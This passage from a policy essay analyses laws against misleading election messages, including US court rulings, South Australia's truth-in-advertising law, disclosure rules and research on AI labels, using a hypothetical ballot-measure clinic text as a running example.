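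The Second Circuit reversed Mackey's conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he agreed to a plan with anyone. Other people had discussed the fake advertisements in private online groups, but there was not enough evidence that he saw those messages. The statute covers conspiracies, which leaves a gap in federal criminal law for a person who posts a lie about how to vote alone. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects such posts.

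The Eighth Circuit considered the constitutional question in August 2026 in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*. Minnesota lets people convicted of felonies vote once they are out of prison. The Alliance argues that the state constitution bars them from voting until they finish their whole sentence, including supervised release. Another state law makes it a crime for people to spread information they know is materially false within 60 days of an election, with the intent of keeping someone from voting. The Alliance feared prosecution and sued.

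The court granted the group a preliminary injunction. It saw the claim as one side of a legal dispute in which the constitution supported one reading and a statute supported the other. It also held, more broadly than such a dispute required, that no traditional exception to the First Amendment covers lies about voting, so even deliberate lies get strict scrutiny unless they amount to something like fraud. Minnesota's law did not require that anyone believe the lie and act on it. The court also thought the law covered too little, since it would punish an advertisement saying that felons can't vote but not one saying that 16-year-olds can.

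The Eighth Circuit's ruling conflicts with Michigan's rule, though both courts relied on the same footnote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018). In it, the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures." The Michigan court took this as support for punishing such lies, while the Eighth Circuit read it to mean that a state may do so only when its law passes the usual First Amendment tests.

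A speaker who tells people to "vote on Wednesday" still has a weaker case than one who makes a claim about felons' voting rights, because no honest reading of the law supports the Wednesday date. A state would also have little time to correct a lie sent on the morning of the election. But in the Eighth Circuit's seven states, a law against trying to mislead voters about the date might now have to survive strict scrutiny.

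### The Measure 5 texts in court

The table applies these rulings to the three clinic warnings and to two messages that interfere with voting itself.

| Message | Can a critic prove it false before the vote? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your clinic could close." | No | Protected |
| "The county will close it by June 30." | No | Protected, probably even if the sender doesn't believe it |
| "The county board has already voted to close your clinic if Measure 5 passes." | Yes, with the board's minutes | Probably protected unless it defames someone |
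| "The election is on Wednesday." | Yes | Punishable in some states if deliberate, but open to challenge |
| "If you vote, debt collectors will get your address." | Often | Possibly intimidation |

The lie about the board's vote has more legal protection than most people would expect. It contains no claim about how to vote and no threat against anyone for voting. The board cannot sue for defamation because it is a public body. A member named in the text might sue, but would have to prove that the sender knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it.

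The "could" version is still safer for the campaign because some states keep laws against false campaign statements, and a campaign might have to pay to fight a complaint that it would eventually win.

Section 11(b) covers votes on ballot measures as well as candidates, so it could apply to messages about Measure 5. If opponents texted patients that the clinic would learn how they had voted and drop anyone who supported the measure, they would be warning people that their own votes could bring them harm, as Wohl and Burkman did. The ordinary warning is different because what happens to the clinic depends on the county's total vote, and the text urges the reader to vote.

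### Whether a narrower law could work

Supporters of a new law have a good argument that counterspeech can't correct tailored messages, because nobody outside the campaign can answer a claim they haven't seen. The courts trusted counterspeech in cases where the truth was easy to find or send. In *Alvarez*, anyone could look up who had won the medal, and in the felon case the Eighth Circuit pointed out that Minnesota already had contact details for every felon under supervision and could text them the truth.

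Courts also judge misleading opinions and forecasts in other fields. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can mislead investors with an honest opinion if it omits important facts about the opinion's basis. A legislature could apply that idea to paid campaign messages, for example by penalizing a sender who warns that a clinic could close while knowing, and not mentioning, that the county has guaranteed its funding. The law could require proof of knowledge, let only a court impose a penalty and exclude parody. A judge would assess what the sender knew at the time and wouldn't have to wait to see whether the clinic closed.

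The comparison with investors has two weaknesses. Even investors have limited protection against predictions, because Congress has given companies a safe harbor for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Companies also accept duties to investors when they choose to sell shares, whereas voters who argue about policy have no such duties and often know little about the budget.

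Someone would also have to decide which facts a fair warning needed to include, and that person might care who wins. The county government would lose revenue if Measure 5 passed, but its lawyers would decide whether opponents had exaggerated the danger to the clinic and whether supporters had broken the same law by promising that nothing would close. An official could overlook the opponents' exaggeration and prosecute the supporters for their promise without saying anything false about either claim. In Ohio, the commission's panel had to take a position on what the Affordable Care Act would pay for while the country was still arguing about it, and its members split.

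That objection is much weaker when the claim concerns a recorded event. A judge can read the minutes and find that the board never voted, regardless of her views on property taxes. Officials could apply a law limited to false statements of present fact, such as South Australia's law on election advertisements, without ruling on predictions. American courts might still strike down such a law, and it would not cover warnings like "your clinic could close."

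## Australia's laws on truth in election advertising

South Australia has penalized misleading election advertisements since 1985, so it has an unusually long record of how officials handle campaign predictions. Because its law covers only statements of fact, officials generally leave predictions alone, however far-fetched. They have acted when an advertisement claimed that an opponent already had a plan. If the Measure 5 campaign took place there, a text saying "your clinic could close" would almost certainly be legal, but the electoral commissioner would probably ask the campaign to withdraw a text claiming there was a secret plan to close the clinic.

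### What section 113 covers

Section 113 of the state's Electoral Act makes it an offense to publish an election advertisement that presents a claim as fact if the claim is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent".

The law defines an advertisement as anything intended to affect an election result, in any medium. The interim report of a study commissioned by the Australian foundation McKinnon lists social media posts, bulk texts and robocalls as examples. The law excludes informal political discussion, so it is unclear whether a chatbot's reply to a single voter would count.

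A statement breaks the law only if it is both incorrect and likely to mislead voters. An accurate headline that leaves readers with a false impression, like the one about the doctor who died after a COVID vaccine, would therefore be legal. The words "to a material extent" exclude small errors. The commission dismissed a complaint about an advertisement that put an overspend at $5 million when the true figure was $3.8 million.

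Prosecutors don't have to prove that the advertiser knew the statement was false, or that it changed anyone's vote. Advertisers have a defense if they took no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known it was wrong. Judges have said that an honest and reasonable mistake would also be a defense.

The electoral commissioner, who also runs the state's elections, enforces the law. Since 1997 the commissioner has been able to ask an advertiser to withdraw an advertisement and publish a retraction in specified words. If the advertiser refuses, the commissioner can ask the state's Supreme Court for an order. The maximum fine is 5,000 Australian dollars for a person and 25,000 for an organization. One person who paid a fine said it was great value because the advertisement got free publicity.

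The court can also void an election if a misleading advertisement probably changed the result, but it has never done so. Jay Weatherill, a former premier (head of the state government), uses an example to explain why in Ng's *Truth in Political Advertising Laws*, a collection of interview summaries. He says a candidate who lost by 150 votes would have to find 76 people who had switched sides because of the advertisement.

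The Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra, adopted almost the same wording in 2020 and first used it in the October 2024 election. The maximum fines that year were $8,000 for a person and $40,500 for an organization. The ANU Law Reform and Social Justice Research Hub has argued that these penalties are far too low to deter well-funded advertisers.

### Fact, opinion and prediction in court

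*Cameron v Becker* (1995) concerned a Labor Party television advertisement about school closures. It said the rival Liberals "have stated that any school with less than three hundred students" would be subject to closure, and that the state had 363 such schools. In the radio interview behind this claim, a Liberal spokesman had actually said that a few very small schools might close, but that his party would not be looking at schools with 300 students.

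The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the Labor official who had authorized the advertisement. Although the closures were in the future, the advertisement claimed to report what the Liberals had already said, so the judges could compare it with the interview. The official argued that he had honestly understood the spokesman that way, but the court found this reading unreasonable. A prediction that the Liberals would close 363 schools might have been legally safer, even though it would have been more alarming and had no better basis.

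In *King v Electoral Commission* (1998), a statement about the future broke the law. Australian voters rank candidates, and when a candidate is eliminated, each of that candidate's votes passes to the voter's next choice, known as a preference. A newspaper advertisement in the 1997 state election warned that a vote for Labor would make its leader, Mike Rann, premier, and that a vote for an independent or the small Democrats party would do the same "thanks to preferences". The judge found this incorrect and misleading because voters decide for themselves where their preferences go. The advertisement presented the outcome as an automatic result of how officials count votes, which anyone can check. The judge let the election stand because he found that the advertisement had not affected the result.

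*Featherston v Tully* (2002) concerned a candidate who told voters he would never support a Labor government, then helped Labor take office after the election left no party with a majority. The court held that he had stated an intention and had not misled anybody at the time. So a campaign promise does not become an offense just because the politician later breaks it.

*Hanna v Sibbons* (2010) concerned Labor leaflets that called a candidate "soft on crime" and quoted his speeches in parliament. He objected that the quotations lacked context, saying he had opposed longer prison terms because he thought they would not reduce crime. The judge treated the label as an opinion. The leaflets showed what it was based on, and readers could look up the speeches and decide for themselves.

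She drew on a defamation case in which Australia's highest court explained that readers recognize an opinion more easily when they can see the facts behind it. A comment without those facts is more likely to count as a statement of fact. By that reasoning, "The county pays a third of your clinic's costs, so Measure 5 could close it" is safer than saying only that the clinic will close. If the campaign wrote "all" instead of "a third", it would be making a false statement of fact, and the opinion based on it might also lose its protection.

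### The "secret plan" to cut doctors and nurses

In May 2021 Peter Malinauskas, then the Labor opposition leader and later premier, shared a news article on Facebook. Its headline mentioned "secret" plans to cut doctors and nurses from Adelaide's hospitals. He added that the Liberal government was "secretly planning to cut even more doctors and nurses".

He had shared a news report, but that was not enough to justify the claim, and the commissioner asked him to retract it. In July he posted a statement that the claim was incorrect and that his office "did not have sufficient evidence to support" it.

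The post warned of loss by telling people that their hospitals would have fewer staff. The commissioner could act without predicting staffing levels because Malinauskas had said that the government was already planning cuts. A plan like that produces evidence, such as budget papers, emails or witnesses to meetings. The commissioner can ask an advertiser for evidence, and the government can respond. If the post had said only that hospitals would lose doctors under the Liberals, no existing evidence could have shown it to be false.

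In a similar case that April, a Liberal flyer had said that "Labor's plan to extend the O-Bahn", a busway in Adelaide, would require the demolition of dozens of homes. There was no evidence that Labor had such a plan, and the commissioner asked for corrections. The flyer made a forecast, but the forecast depended on a claim about the present that the Liberals could not support.

A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that no hidden plan existed. South Australia's commissioner can partly avoid this difficulty by asking for the advertiser's evidence. But if a government is planning cuts and hides the papers well, an opponent who heard about the cuts from a frightened official may have to retract a true statement.

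Campaigns can also avoid the law by phrasing a claim as a prediction. In 2022 Labor advertised that ambulance ramping, when ambulances wait outside full hospitals, was "worse than ever". *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?* (Farrell, 2026) reports that ambulances had spent 1,522 hours waiting that February, 47% less than the 2,868 hours of the previous October. The commissioner told Labor to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction. An advertisement saying "Ramping will be worse than ever if the Liberals win" would probably have been legal, because it is a prediction.

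### What happens to complaints

The commission doesn't have the staff to monitor advertising, so it waits for complaints, mostly from the major parties. McKinnon's interim report gives these outcomes for the 2022 state election.

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Not upheld | 83 |
| Too little evidence from the person complaining | 10 |
| Request to stop publishing | 11 |
| Request to withdraw or retract | 9 |
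| Other remedy | 2 |
| Warning | 2 |
| Total | 117 |

About one in five complaints therefore led to some action. Elsewhere, the same report gives the total as 122. Farrell gives the same total and counts 12 requests for removal. The two sets of figures may be based on different categories.

The commission received 63 complaints in 2010. Complaints have probably increased since then, and the commissioner, Mick Sherry, blames social media. But the trend is uncertain because the commission changed how it counted them between 2014, when it recorded 90, and 2018, when it recorded 35. It prosecuted nobody over advertising in the four state elections from 2010 to 2022, though it prosecuted a local council candidate in 2018.

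Parties usually comply with the commissioner's requests. In 2022 one party refused to retract an advertisement after getting detailed advice from a senior barrister, which people involved in South Australian campaigns considered unprecedented.

The March 2026 election seems to have been quieter. Farrell, writing in the last week of the campaign, found no reports of a retraction or even a complaint. The parties may have become more careful, but press reports are a poor guide to the number of complaints, since the commission rejects most complaints and few are newsworthy. The commissioner had planned to double the staff investigating claims that year, so the commission was not expecting a quiet election.

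### What politicians and officials told Ng

Yee-Fui Ng, a law scholar at Monash University, carried out the most detailed study of how these laws work in practice. Ng interviewed 34 people, including former premiers, party officials and electoral commissioners, and made 25 recommendations (McKinnon, 2024).

The South Australians she interviewed mostly supported the law and said it had changed how they campaigned. Weatherill told her that Labor's head office would not approve an advertisement until it had a file of evidence for each claim. The fine mattered less to him than losing a day of a four-week campaign to headlines about a false advertisement. An official from one party said the party had destroyed hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of printed material because of a single word or sentence.

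All of them also said that the law had not discouraged legitimate speech. This is encouraging, but the sample leaned toward experienced politicians and officials from the major parties, which have lawyers. A first-time candidate who decided not to print a leaflet because of the law would have been much harder to find. The evidence about the law's benefits is mixed. One party official said that campaigns in other states make claims nobody could get away with in South Australia, but Dee Madigan, who has written hundreds of political advertisements, said that hers were no different there. Settling this would require comparing advertisements from states with and without the law.

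Ng also found that parties had used complaints to hurt their opponents, especially in 2018 and 2022. A lawyer who volunteers for the Liberals said parties filed several complaints at once to "bog the other side down". Sherry said that successful complainants would tell the media that the independent umpire had found their opponent lied.

Parties accused of misleading voters have delayed rulings. Weatherill described a complaint that Labor made about electricity prices roughly two months before an election. Labor's opponents kept sending the commissioner more information and asking for a fair hearing, and the ruling came one day before the vote, when they could safely ignore it. He also complained that trivial errors and enormous lies receive the same public finding, so a party caught in a serious lie can find a small mistake by its opponent and claim that both sides are equally bad. Rann,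 also a former premier, said he wasn't aware of parties filing multiple complaints.

Canberra's law has a shorter and less contentious record. Ng (2025) reports in *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election* that the territory's commissioner upheld one complaint, about a Labor advertisement that misquoted a Liberal politician on abortion. The president of the Canberra Liberals complained that a misleading advertisement had run on prime-time television during a football final but was retracted only on social media. Another party complained three and a half weeks before the election and got a ruling only a day or two before it.

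A Labor official in Canberra also described anonymous letters telling a whole suburb that the government would knock down all the houses and build apartments. Nobody could use the law to have them corrected because the sender was unknown.

Ng's first recommendation is to keep these laws limited to statements of fact, excluding opinions and predictions. She accepts that campaigns can escape the laws by rewording a claim as a prediction. But she argues that a regulator would struggle to judge predictions, and that the narrow scope has kept the laws constitutional and protected free speech. Sherry agrees, saying he could not administer a law that went beyond facts.

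Ng's findings also suggest how the law might encourage forecasts that nobody can check. South Australian parties have lawyers examine the wording of their advertisements, and the easiest way to make a doubtful claim legally safe is to reword it as a forecast. Neither Ng nor the commission has measured how often parties do this.

### "Mediscare" and the attempts at a federal law

Australia has no law requiring truth in election advertising at the federal level, and its best-known warning of loss came from a federal election. In 2016 the Labor opposition claimed in its campaign that the governing coalition would privatize Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government had considered contracting out Medicare's payment processing, but Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull denied any plan to sell Medicare itself. On election day, voters received texts that appeared to come from "Medicare"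 and warned that Turnbull planned to privatize it. Journalists called the campaign "Mediscare", and the coalition narrowly won the election.

Federal police investigated the texts and found no offense. Parliament later made it a crime to impersonate a government body and required campaign texts to say who had authorized them. These changes addressed the apparent sender of a message but did not regulate the content of the warning.

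Section 113 would have covered part of the campaign. "You will lose Medicare" is a prediction, but a commissioner could have asked Labor for evidence of a plan to privatize it. A plan is easier to check than a forecast only if both sides agree on what "privatize" means. Labor would have pointed to the payment system, and the commissioner would have had to decide, during the election, whether contracting out an office function counts as privatizing Medicare.

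The federal parliament banned untrue election advertising in 1983 and repealed the ban the following year, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Trust in the electoral system*. The ban covered any untrue, misleading or deceptive statement, which made it broader than the law South Australia passed in 1985. One reason a parliamentary committee gave for the repeal was that facts are difficult to separate from predictions and opinions.

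The federal government introduced a new bill on truth in election advertising in November 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the May 2025 election. New South Wales has no such law either. The New Daily's *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (2026), written by an advocate of these laws, reports that more than 31,500 people in the state had signed a petition for one. The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026) reports that neither major party committed to a law when the state parliament debated the petition.

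### The consumer-law test for forecasts

Australian law already has a test for forecasts, but it applies only in business. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a statement about the future is misleading if the person who made it had no reasonable grounds for it. Suppose the owner of a café tells a buyer that the business will earn $200,000 next year, and it earns $90,000. The mistake alone doesn't make the statement misleading. A court would ask what evidence the owner had when she made it, such as past accounts or a signed catering contract. If she produces no evidence, the court will presume that she had no reasonable grounds.

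The test would work even for a warning about a ballot measure that fails, because a judge examines the owner's evidence and not the café's later earnings.

The reasonable-grounds test in the Australian Consumer Law doesn't apply to election campaigns because the law covers only conduct "in trade or commerce". In *Durant v Greiner* (1990), a New South Wales court considered a politician's campaign statement under a similar provision and held that politics is not a commercial activity. The Australia Institute's *We can handle the truth* points out that companies and regulators routinely decide what is true under consumer law. Parliament could extend the test to paid election advertising by writing it into electoral law.

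A commissioner applying it to a campaign text would first decide what an ordinary reader would take the text to predict. She would then ask the campaign for the evidence it had when it sent the text, and judge whether that evidence could reasonably support the prediction. The larger parties in South Australia would find this partly familiar, since Labor there already prepares a file of evidence for each advertisement.

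### Measure 5 under both tests

Suppose both tests applied to the Measure 5 texts and that, as before, no official has proposed closing the clinic.

| Text | Section 113 | Reasonable grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "If Measure 5 passes, your clinic could close." | Legal, as a prediction | Depends on how likely readers think the text makes closure sound |
| "The county will cut $2 million from your clinic and close it by June 30." | Probably legal, unless it implies that the county has decided | Misleading, unless the campaign has evidence for the amount and date |
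| "They plan to close your clinic, and they won't admit it until after the vote." | The commissioner would probably ask for a retraction | Adds little, since the claim is about the present |
| "The county board has already voted to close your clinic if Measure 5 passes." | Illegal, as the minutes show | Adds little, for the same reason |

The reasonable-grounds test most affects the forecast that gives a date. The campaign would have to show where it got the $2 million figure and the June 30 date, and if it had made them up, the commissioner could act before the election.

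The "could" version would still be difficult to judge. If readers take it to mean that the clinic might close, the county's share of the costs is probably enough to support it. If they take it to mean that the clinic is likely to close, the campaign would need much more evidence, such as an estimate of how much money the tax cap would take from the county and how the clinic would manage without it. The commissioner could survey voters about how they understood the claim, but there would hardly be time in the last week of a campaign. The test would therefore work better against invented details than against vague warnings, and a careful campaign might respond by removing the details.

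### Objections to judging a campaign's grounds

Corrections are already too slow under the simpler law. The claim about doctors and nurses stayed uncorrected for seven weeks, longer than an election campaign. Judging whether evidence is reasonable would usually take longer than checking a board's minutes. The campaign would have to supply the evidence, though, and the case would be easy if it had none. A short deadline would help, and Sherry already demands answers within two hours on polling day. But a campaign could still send many texts the night before the vote and explain them afterward.

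The free-speech objection is more serious. Australia's highest court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the constitution, though the constitution has no equivalent of the First Amendment. A law that restricts this freedom must be proportionate to its purpose, and *Cameron v Becker* upheld section 113 partly on that basis. *Regulating Truth and Lies in Political Advertising* (Pender, 2022) concludes that the existing state and territory laws would probably survive a new challenge but that stricter ones might not. A law like section 113 would probably not survive a challenge in the United States, where courts have struck down narrower laws.

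The test could also favor whoever controls the information. County officials who intended to close the clinic could withhold the draft budget and then complain that the campaign had no grounds for its warning. Groups without economists or lawyers would also have trouble showing grounds for a sensible guess. A fair test would have to accept modest evidence from people who couldn't reasonably get more, but that would also make it easier for a misleading campaign to pass.

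More complaints would almost certainly follow, because nearly every campaign makes forecasts and each side considers the other's unreasonable. South Australian parties already use rulings about facts to attack each other, and they would soon advertise a ruling that an opponent had no reasonable grounds for a forecast as proof that the opponent had lied. Letting the commissioner dismiss weak complaints quickly, as Ng recommends for the existing law, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

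Tailored texts would weaken both tests. South Australia's parties catch each other's false claims by watching the same television and reading the same Facebook pages, and they might not see texts sent to individual patients. Patients could complain about an unlawful text themselves, but only if they doubted it, and they might not know who had sent it.

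## Disclosure laws and tests of whether labels work

A disclosure rule requires a sender to tell readers something about a message, such as who paid for it, without anyone having to judge whether the message is true. It can therefore cover "your clinic could close", which Australian officials don't act on because it is a prediction. But most American rules on AI in campaigns apply only to images, audio and video, so in most states the opponents of Measure 5 could send an AI-written text with that warning and not label it as AI. A label might make little difference anyway, since the main experiment on written messages did not detect that labels made them less persuasive. A public archive of targeted messages would probably help more, but no law discussed here clearly creates one for private texts.

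### Who paid

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on naming a message's sponsor in federal elections. The FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* lists broadcast advertisements, mass mailings, phone banks and bulk emails from political committees among the messages that need a notice, but it does not list text messages.

The gap seems to go back to 2002, when Target Wireless planned to send sports scores and news to phones with a political line attached, such as "Kids are Winners with Smith". The company argued that a text could hold only 160 characters and that a required notice would keep candidates from using the medium (FEC, 2002). The FEC exempted text messages for practical reasons, according to a legal note on LexBlog.

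Those reasons are weak for a message as short as the clinic warning. "If Measure 5 passes, your clinic could close." is 45 characters long, and the FEC's sample notice, "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee", is 48. The two would have fit together in a single text even in 2002. The FEC is unlikely to revisit the question soon. After a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, it said it would update its guidance once it regained a quorum.

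The federal rule on email applies when a political committee sends more than 500 "substantially similar" emails, so a campaign whose AI writes a different argument for each voter might claim that few of its emails are similar enough to count.

State law would govern a county measure, and California requires a sponsor's name on mass texts. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission, in its chart *Political Advertising Disclosures* (2025), tells candidates to write either "Paid for by" or "With" followed by their name and office, as in "Ana with Smith for Mayor". In an exchange of several texts on one day, only the first needs the notice. California's *Government Code § 84501* also exempts messages to people who asked for them and replies to a message the recipient sent. A voter who texts the campaign a question a week later can therefore get an answer without the sponsor's name.

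Ballot measure committees in California must also identify themselves, according to the FPPC's *Advertisement Disclosures* (2024). The manual says the state's disclosure law does not regulate the truth of political messages, because the First Amendment broadly protects such speech. A reader of the clinic text would learn which committee sent it and could look up its funders, though a name such as "Neighbors for Healthy Families" might not tell her much about the committee. The disclosure would not tell her anything about the clinic's chances.

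### That AI made the message

At least 29 states restrict AI in campaign advertising, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by FiftyPlusOne. Most of these states only require a label on advertisements that show a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did. Many of the laws apply only if the sender meant to harm the candidate, and many apply only in the 60 or 90 days before an election. A few states go further. Minnesota, for example, bans such fakes even when they are labeled, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

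The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) covers ballot measures as well as candidates and lists text among the content it covers. But it requires a label only when a sender uses AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human", and it exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text. The clinic text would therefore need no label, though an AI voice reading the same words over the phone probably would.

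In the same session, North Dakota lawmakers also extended a ban on false information in political advertisements to text messages, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025). The ban might cover a text claiming that the county board has already voted to close the clinic. It would not cover a text saying that the board could close it. The ban would be open to challenge because the Eighth Circuit's rulings apply in North Dakota.

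California's AI label is separate from the deepfake laws that a federal judge struck down. According to the FPPC chart, the label is required on radio, television and social media advertisements that contain AI-made images, audio or video, but only if a reasonable person would take the material as authentic, or would understand an altered recording very differently from the original. The chart's entry on text messages doesn't mention AI.

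Campaigns don't always label the fakes these laws target. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's AI video of John Cornyn dancing had a small-print label, while Cornyn's AI video attacking Paxton had none, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.

### That the reader is talking to a bot

North Dakota's label law exempts AI-generated text, and California's bot law applies only to deception. Javaid reported in July 2026 that campaigns in both states must disclose in their first message that a virtual assistant is texting voters, but the statutes require less than that.

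California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot online to influence a vote if the user intends to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. Intent to deceive people about the content is hard to prove when the message is an unfalsifiable forecast. A campaign could have an AI tell patients that the clinic could close, hide that it is an AI, and argue that it deceived nobody about the content because the clinic could in fact close.

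It is also unclear whether the law covers private text messages, because it defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required a bot to identify itself when it first communicates with someone and to answer truthfully if asked whether it is human, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. A committee blocked the bill in August 2025.

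New Jersey has had a stricter law since 2020. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 486* (2019), anyone who uses an online bot to seek support for a candidate, party or "public question" must disclose the bot at the outset. Public questions include ballot measures, and prosecutors don't have to prove an intent to deceive. Fines start at $2,500 and reach $10,000 for a third offense.

But the New Jersey law also defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, and it defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not directly generated by a live person. In most AI texting programs, the AI only answers people who reply. Vector Political's 2.5 million texts led to about 25,000 conversations, so even with ten AI replies in each, the AI would have written only about a tenth of the messages. A campaign could therefore argue that its account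 is not a bot.

A newer proposal, Bill A4729, would close part of this gap. Introduced in March 2026, it would require chatbots that use generative AI to disclose that they do so before giving voters election-related information or describing a candidate's record, positions or qualifications. National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026) reports that the bill covers text and sets fines of $6,000 for a first offense and $12,000 after that. The bill went to the Assembly's Appropriations committee in May and was still pending in June, according to Legilist's *A 4729* (2026).

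The bill's examples of election-related information include dates, voter eligibility, polling places and the certification of results, but not what a ballot measure would do. A chatbot could therefore discuss the clinic's future at length and might need to disclose that it is AI only when a patient asked where to vote. A New York State Senate bill with simpler wording would have covered any political communication by phone, email or other message that uses AI to hold a human-like conversation.

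Some people in the texting business favor disclosure. Tom Carroll, who runs the AI texting company Convos, told Deseret News that personalized AI outreach will work only if campaigns are open about using it. Josh Justice, who runs a rival service, told Javaid that campaigns should tell voters immediately when a bot is trying to persuade them.

### Why this reader was chosen

None of these American rules would require the opponents of Measure 5 to tell a patient that they texted her because she uses the clinic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires something close to that. It covers political advertising "by any means", including messages about local referendums, and has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission.

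If the county were in an EU country and the opponents paid a company to send the text, the company would have to label it as a political advertisement. The label would have to name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, identify the vote concerned and disclose any targeting. The text would also have to include or link to a notice giving the amount spent and whether the money came from inside the EU. The regulation does not govern the content of advertisements, so the word "could" would not exempt the text.

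For online advertisements, the sender must also explain which groups it targeted, what kinds of personal data it used, how many people received the advertisement and whether AI was used in targeting or delivery. It may use personal data to target people only if it collected the data from them and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It may not profile people using sensitive data, which in EU law includes health data. These rules would make it very hard for a campaign to target clinic patients.

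The regulation does not define "online", so it is unclear whether its targeting rules cover ordinary text messages. It is also less clear who must label a text that a campaign sends from its own phones, because the duty to label falls on the business that publishes or delivers the advertisement.

The regulation requires disclosure of AI used in targeting or delivery, but not of AI used in writing, which falls under another EU law, the AI Act. Under Article 50 of the act as adopted in 2024, companies must design chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, including text. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The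 act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

A campaign could avoid the publishing duty by having a staff member read and approve the clinic text, and it is doubtful whether a private text counts as published. The chatbot duty would be harder to avoid because the assistant writes to voters directly.

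### Does an AI label weaken a message?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of labels on written messages. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

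Support rose by an average of 9.74 points across all three groups. The table shows how much more or less it rose with an AI label.

| Comparison | Difference in points (95% range) |
|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.1 (−1.7 to 2.0) |
| AI label against human label | −1.0 (−2.9 to 0.8) |
| AI label against human label, leaving out people who doubted the label they saw | −1.8 (−3.7 to 0.1) |

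The first comparison is closest to what a labeling law would do, since messages written by people would carry no label. At most, the label would reduce the message's effect by 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of that effect. The label also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The label did change what people believed about the author. About 95% of those told that AI wrote the message believed it, whereas only 31% of those told nothing guessed that it was AI. But people didn't judge the argument more harshly because they thought AI wrote it. Older readers were an exception, reacting about 3 points worse to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written. Because that result compares two labels, it doesn't show that older voters would react worse to a text with an AI label than to one with no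 label.

The messages were calm and full of evidence, and they concerned policies on which few people had firm views. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to weaken a message more if it sounds personal or human. An alarming text about "your clinic" may be closer to that kind of message. The label also described the AI as an expert, which no law requires, and a plainer label might have made the AI seem less credible.

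### Does a label hurt the sponsor?

Labels on video seem to matter more. *In Disclaimers We Trust*, a report from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, examines the disclaimers that states require on AI-made political advertisements. Kuckuk (2025), who presented research on labels to Vermont's legislature, said the evidence shows that the effects are small, the wording matters, and a label may hurt the campaign that uses it.

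In June 2026, FiftyPlusOne described a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants that had similar results. Researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted them less and were less receptive to the message. Consultants have a commercial interest in how states regulate their advertisements, so an independent replication would be valuable.

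These findings are compatible with the result for written messages. Learning that AI made a video of a candidate gives viewers reason to doubt that the event took place, which is usually what the video is meant to show, whereas learning that AI wrote "your clinic could close" tells readers nothing new about the county's budget. People may also trust a message less without being less persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ratings of political messages did not necessarily match how much the messages persuaded them. In the study by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, people also disapproved of AI outreach but were no less willing to take part.

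If a label does hurt the sponsor, it gives campaigns a reason to stop making deceptive videos, but with texts it mostly encourages them to avoid the label, which they can easily do by having a staff member retype the AI's sentence. None of these experiments measured turnout, and none tested whether a sponsor's name or an explanation of the targeting makes people more skeptical of a warning of loss. A campaign could cheaply test the effect of an explanation by adding "You got this text because you use the county clinic" to a random half of its messages.

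### An archive of targeted messages

Labels do not show readers when forecasts conflict with each other. If the opponents warn patients about the clinic, parents about the after-school program and rural residents about the fire station, each reader could see an accurate label and still not know about the other two texts. A reporter with access to all three could publish them side by side.

Meta and Google already run public libraries of the political advertisements shown on their services in the United States. The EU regulation requires very large platforms to keep similar collections. It also orders the European Commission to set up a public repository for all online political advertisements, each of which must stay available for seven years after it last ran. Meta and Google have withdrawn from political advertising in the EU, so the largest platforms will add less to the repository than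 lawmakers expected.

These archives were not designed for private texts and emails. Researchers can collect some of those themselves, as Mathur and colleagues did with more than 300,000 campaign emails, but narrowly targeted messages are hard to catch this way. If the county has 150,000 voters and 100 of them volunteer to forward every political text they get, a version sent to 500 voters has only about a 28% chance of reaching at least one volunteer. A reporter would need two such versions to show a contradiction, and the chance of catching both is about 8%. These estimates hold if the campaign picks recipients at random and separately for each version. If it texts only clinic patients, only volunteers who are patients could receive the message.

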